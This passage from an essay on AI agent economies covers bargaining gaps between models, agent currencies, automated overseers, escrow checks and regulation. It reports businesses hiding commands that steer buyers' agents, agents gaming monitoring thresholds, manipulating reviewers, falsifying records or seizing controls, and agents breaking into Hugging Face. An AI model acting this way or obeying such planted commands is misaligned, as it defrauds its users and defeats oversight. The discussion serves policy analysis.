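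To measure how much money a weaker agent loses, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models they considered, with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. Weaker sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 got 7% to 14% less for the same goods, while weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property must dominate these figures. The weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, were already old at the time.

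If the pattern held more widely, a small trader with a cheap agent would be at greater risk than a shopper with one. Weak agents also overspent more often. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main comparison, went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the strongest models.

One result is evidence against the feared feedback loop in which wealth buys better agents and better agents bring more wealth. Agents with large budgets bargained less hard and often accepted the first price they could afford. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points lower at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. Part of that gap may be mechanical, since a buyer with little money can only close deals at low prices. A rich user could also avoid the weaker bargaining by giving the agent a lower budget.

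In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, agents had to find a suitable business before bargaining. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase succeeded only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the researchers scored it by its value to the customer minus the price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible total when they were given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves.

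When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market. So the ranking of agents depends on the task, and a model's general reputation for capability is only a rough guide to how much its customers will benefit.

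More capable models did resist fraud better. Some businesses listed false awards in their descriptions or hid commands there telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to businesses that used such commands. Someone with a weak agent may lose more to a single dishonest seller than to years of slightly worse bargaining. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

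Anthropic's office market, where staff listed more than 500 of their own belongings, is the closest thing to a test with real goods. In the two runs with mixed models, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average and got prices about $2.50 better per item, whether they bought or sold. That was a large advantage in a market where the average item cost about $20.

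In Anthropic's study, weaker buyers lost about as much as weaker sellers, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. This may be because used goods have no official retail price to protect a poor negotiator. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

The participants were volunteers from one company, which sells both models and so has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one is worth paying for. The experiment lasted only a week, too short to show whether small advantages build up into lasting inequality.

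Its most worrying result is that people didn't notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Customers usually leave a bad service, but they won't know to leave if they can't tell it from a good one.

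## What deliberate design would change, and whether a boundary would hold

Users who can't tell a good bargain from a poor one won't push the market to correct itself, so any correction has to come from its rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes many such rules. Some limit how much trouble can cross between the agent economy and the human one. Others change how agents deal with each other, and would matter even if the boundary were fully open. The paper often discusses the two kinds together, although a rule can serve one purpose well and the other not at all.

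### Slowing what crosses the boundary

The main proposal for lowering permeability is an agent currency, money that only agents use, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Agents could trade with each other at full speed while the exchange into dollars stayed slow enough to supervise. An owner could convert dollars into a budget for computing power, or credits into a budget for actions in the real world. Tomašev and colleagues want regulation and some human oversight of this exchange, because unrestricted conversion would defeat the purpose of a separate currency. They don't propose a specific limit. One model they discuss is the community currency, a form of local money. Some designers would forbid exchanging it for ordinary money, while a looser version would allow a small amount of exchange.

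Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million credits trade at $1 each and the exchange redeems at most 2% of them a day. A fault in a popular agent then halves the credits' value, but the exchange still pays the old price, so every holder wants to redeem. The cap limits first-day redemptions to $200,000, whereas free exchange would allow up to $10 million. Redeeming everything would take 50 days, which gives supervisors time to lower the price or suspend redemptions.

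The cap slows the outflow, but the credits have still lost $5 million in value. The few holders who redeem at $1 pass $100,000 of that loss to whoever funds the exchange. If the other holders are firms that were counting on their credits to pay for supplies, the loss hurts the human economy even though little money has moved. A cap could also start a rush, since anyone who expects a queue has a reason to join it early.

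Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the agent economy into partly isolated markets, perhaps with several specialised currencies. In an example from the December 2025 follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety*, an agent in a market for running code could not directly call an agent in a market for data. Its request would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. Such partitions mainly protect agent markets from each other. They help people outside only if trouble in one market would otherwise have grown large enough to reach them.

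Some failures will be too fast for people to catch, as the 2010 flash crash was. For these, Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that can freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold a suspicious transaction, and pass only the hardest cases to human experts. The December paper adds a scale of responses. The system might first raise transaction costs or limit how often certain agents can act, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the paper recommends hidden triggers that change over time. But honest users couldn't predict a freeze either, and a mistaken one could leave a hospital's purchasing agent unable to order supplies.

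The strictness of the boundary would depend on the sector. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents for higher-risk sectors may need testing in a sealed environment first, while agents for low-risk sectors may not. This is sensible, but somewhat hard to reconcile with their description of agents as flexible capital. If the same agent can book a holiday and order medicines, a regulator has to classify the task as well as the agent.

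### Changing the rules inside

The proposals for the market's internal rules begin with fairness. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an auction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same budget. Each user's agent would bid for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The outcome would be fair if no user preferred another user's purchases and leftover money to their own, which Dworkin calls the "envy test".

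Equal budgets would stop rich users from simply outbidding poor ones, but they wouldn't make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in Anthropic's office market the stronger model got better prices even though everyone had the same budget. People without agents would need another way to have their preferences counted.

A second idea is the "mission economy", a market that rewards agents for progress towards an agreed public goal, such as responding to climate change. The reward is hard to design because agents may find ways to collect it without advancing the goal. Critics of similar policies for human economies also complain that planners favour particular solutions and overlook side effects. Prices can also discourage harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests charging agents that fill a shared database with near-duplicates, because the clutter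 makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The fee would rise with a new entry's similarity to existing ones.

Agents also need a way to decide whom to trust. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed certificate. For example, a marketplace could give one to a seller's agent after a successful sale. A later buyer can check that the marketplace issued it and that nobody has altered it, but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules.

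Equal budgets fail if one person can pose as thousands. In the x402 data, one operator ran 337 wallets, which shows how easily someone can multiply accounts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest proof of personhood, a check that a unique human stands behind an account. Some systems have people vouch for each other, and others scan the iris. "Virtual Agent Economies" calls this check a "carefully controlled point of permeability" because it links a digital identity to a person outside the market. Good design can therefore mean opening the boundary at a chosen place, in this case to let in a fact about the human world without requiring any money to leave the market.

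### Value and risk use the same channels

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which has since been revised, addresses a broader risk than market crashes. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise from many limited agents combining their skills. It proposes four layers of defence, the first of which is a well-designed market that would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would approve outputs such as payments before they took effect.

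"Virtual Agent Economies" then raises the most serious objection to its own plan, which it calls the "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that makes this possible could also let harm out. A channel that lets an agent order medicine for a clinic also lets it order the wrong medicine for a thousand clinics, and closing the channel prevents both. This is another reason to prefer gated channels to a complete seal, as the paper does.

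They also doubt that human reviewers can keep up at these gates. A highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Even ordinary trade could be too much for them. From January to June 2026, x402 carried an average of 145,500 payments a day on Base. Checking each one for thirty seconds would take about 150 people working eight-hour days. At $20 an hour, a check would cost about 17 cents, more than half the value of the average payment. Reviewers could check only large payments, but an agent could then split a large payment into smaller ones.

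Isolation can also fail outright, as it did for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

"Virtual Agent Economies" replies that no single defence has to be perfect. If the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons, another layer should catch a problem that gets past one. The paper also recommends starting with narrow, controllable uses. This makes leakage easier to handle, because a market that only schedules electricity on one campus needs few channels, and its designers can list them all. It helps much less with a general market of personal assistants, whose users want them to be able to do almost anything.

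### What happened to closed currencies in games

Game companies have already tried to keep a currency inside a boundary. The European Central Bank's *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) sorts virtual currencies into three types. A closed currency, such as the Gold that World of Warcraft players earn and spend in the game, has almost no link to the real economy. People can buy a one-way currency with real money but can't convert it back. A two-way currency converts in both directions, like the Linden Dollar in the virtual world Second Life, which traded at around 260 to the US dollar.

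An agent currency with supervised exchange would be a two-way currency with a limit. World of Warcraft suggests that some people would evade even a complete ban on exchange. Its publisher forbade players to trade Gold for real money and could ban the accounts of those who did, but the ECB noted that a black market seemed to exist anyway. *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom* considers such trade inevitable because players also live in the wider economy. The owners of agents do too, so one owner could send credits to another inside the market and receive dollars by bank transfer outside it, and the market's records would show only a gift.

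Value could also leave the market through purchases. The ECB classifies currencies by whether holders can spend them on real goods, as well as whether they can exchange them for money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying some agent currencies to shared computing power, which is valuable outside the market. If an owner could buy computing time with credits and resell it for dollars, a cap at the official exchange wouldn't stop the outflow.

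A leaky gate can still limit contagion by reducing how much crosses it. Black-market sales take effort and put the seller's account at risk, so a ban can reduce them. But the games offer only limited reassurance about contagion. In August 2007, Ginko Financial, a bank inside Second Life that had offered interest of up to 69.7% a year, went bankrupt and cost residents about $750,000. The ECB concluded that virtual currency schemes could not endanger the wider financial system because they were small, had limited links to the real economy and lacked wide acceptance. It added that its assessment could change if usage grew significantly. The "vast" agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect would not have the protection of being small.

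A gate also gives power to whoever runs it. Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, could create Linden Dollars as it wished and change the rules for everyone who held them. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that its own plan carries a similar danger, because powerful people or the agents themselves might take over the central controls and switch them off or use them as a weapon.

### Open standards and the boundary

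The open standards that Tomašev and colleagues recommend could also make it easier to connect an agent market to ordinary shops and banks, which would raise permeability.

The two aims are compatible if the standard includes the limits. For example, it could require every payment to include proof that the agent is registered, and reject payments above a cap. Shared record formats would also help investigators trace a fault across platforms. But this works only if the standard's designers include the limits and companies accept them. A company that found a stricter standard costly could stay with a looser one such as x402, so the collective action problem would return.

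### What an automatic check can establish

If people can't check every transaction, software will have to check most of them. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents and asked, among other things, whether each ensures that the work it accepts met the agreed terms. None fully does, seven do so partly or under extra assumptions, and five don't at all. x402 is among the five because it authorises a payment without establishing anything about the work.

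Escrow shows how this can go wrong. A contract holds the buyer's money until an evaluator approves the work, but the contract may check only that the approval came from the right party. Sun and colleagues tested an escrow standard, ERC-8183, on document tasks with results that software could verify. When whoever controlled the evaluator's address made the decision, the escrow paid for all 12 submissions that broke the terms and for only 8 of the 16 that met them. Adding an objective test stopped all 12 bad payments, but half of the submissions that met the terms still went unpaid because workers couldn't start the test themselves. Once they could, the escrow paid for all 16.

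Sun and colleagues designed these cases to expose failures, so the results don't indicate how often escrow goes wrong in practice. The results do show that better rules can fix some failures without a human reviewer. But the fix depends on having an objective test, and there is none for a legal memo or a holiday plan. AI judges could assess such work, but Sun and colleagues warn that judges built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would also undermine the layers of defence proposed in the December paper, which are meant to fail for unrelated reasons.

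A gate built on current systems could therefore enforce a spending cap or confirm that a payment was authorized, but it couldn't reliably prevent payment for worthless work.

### Governing agents without a boundary

Governments could instead regulate agents as participants in the ordinary economy. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) set out what this would require, starting with a system of identity, which agents lack. People tend to take such systems for granted, although states had to create them. China's Qin dynasty, for example, imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts.

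One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for whatever it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. If a shopkeeper tells her agent to "go make $1 million" and it defrauds a supplier, she can truthfully say that she neither asked for fraud nor expected it. Hadfield and Koh conclude that agents will probably need new liability rules.

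Another option is to give agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations. An agent could then be sued in its own name, but it would need enough assets to cover the damage, and a court would have to be able to seize them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes two measures that would help: a bond that agents post before taking on high-stakes work, and insurance with premiums that rise with the risk.

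Records of past behaviour would let traders avoid agents that had cheated. Hadfield and Koh caution that permanent records can also lead traders to give too much business to a few agents with long, favourable histories, and that agents might erase or falsify their records. They consider licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance, and rules that confine agents to approved platforms.

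Confining agents to approved platforms is similar to using a gated channel, so the two approaches overlap. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend new liability law that would treat a group of coordinated agents as one accountable entity, like a company. The disagreement is mostly about whether a separate market is worth building on top of such rules.

Regulating agents directly would cover cases that a market boundary misses, such as an assistant that buys from an ordinary web shop with a saved card, or agents that work inside a single firm. A country could also begin on its own, although agents might then operate from abroad. The main weakness is speed, because the threat of a lawsuit encourages care beforehand but no court can halt a crash that lasts minutes. If many agents behaving normally cause the crash, there may also be nobody to blame. Identity and liability are therefore the better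 foundation for most agent activity, while caps and automatic freezes make most sense where losses could spread quickly.

### What regulators are testing

Tomašev and colleagues want supervised pilots before any large rollout. Each would be a small agent market with a specific task, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, running a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or sharing out water in a farming district. Pilots with real tasks would have an advantage over simulations because consequences can affect how agents behave. Zhang and Shang's agents, for example, almost stopped lending to each other when running out of energy had no consequences.

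Regulators have begun to test agents, but their announced trials are narrower than this. In August 2026, four Hong Kong regulators and the technology hub Cyberport chose 36 uses of AI from nearly 100 proposals for a sandbox that focuses on agents. The uses involve 30 financial institutions, according to the Hong Kong government. Examples in an annex from the MPFA (2026), the city's pension regulator, include payments by agents and a team of agents that detects fraud. Neither is a market where agents trade with one another. The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils first cohort of GenAI Sandbox* reported that technical trials were due to start later that year.

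In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority is running a sandbox for companies that issue stablecoins, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The sandbox tests a form of money that agents use, but not how the agents would behave. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury has made a "trust framework" for agent payments a high priority. The work would cover who is accountable when agents transact, how to settle disputes, and how to verify an agent's identity. This work is much closer to Hadfield and Koh's programme than to a separate agent economy.

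The Treasury describes agent payments as a practical stand-in for more complex autonomous financial systems. That is reasonable for questions of identity and liability, which arise even when one agent makes one purchase. But contagion depends on many agents reacting to each other, so a trial of individual payments could succeed without revealing anything about it.
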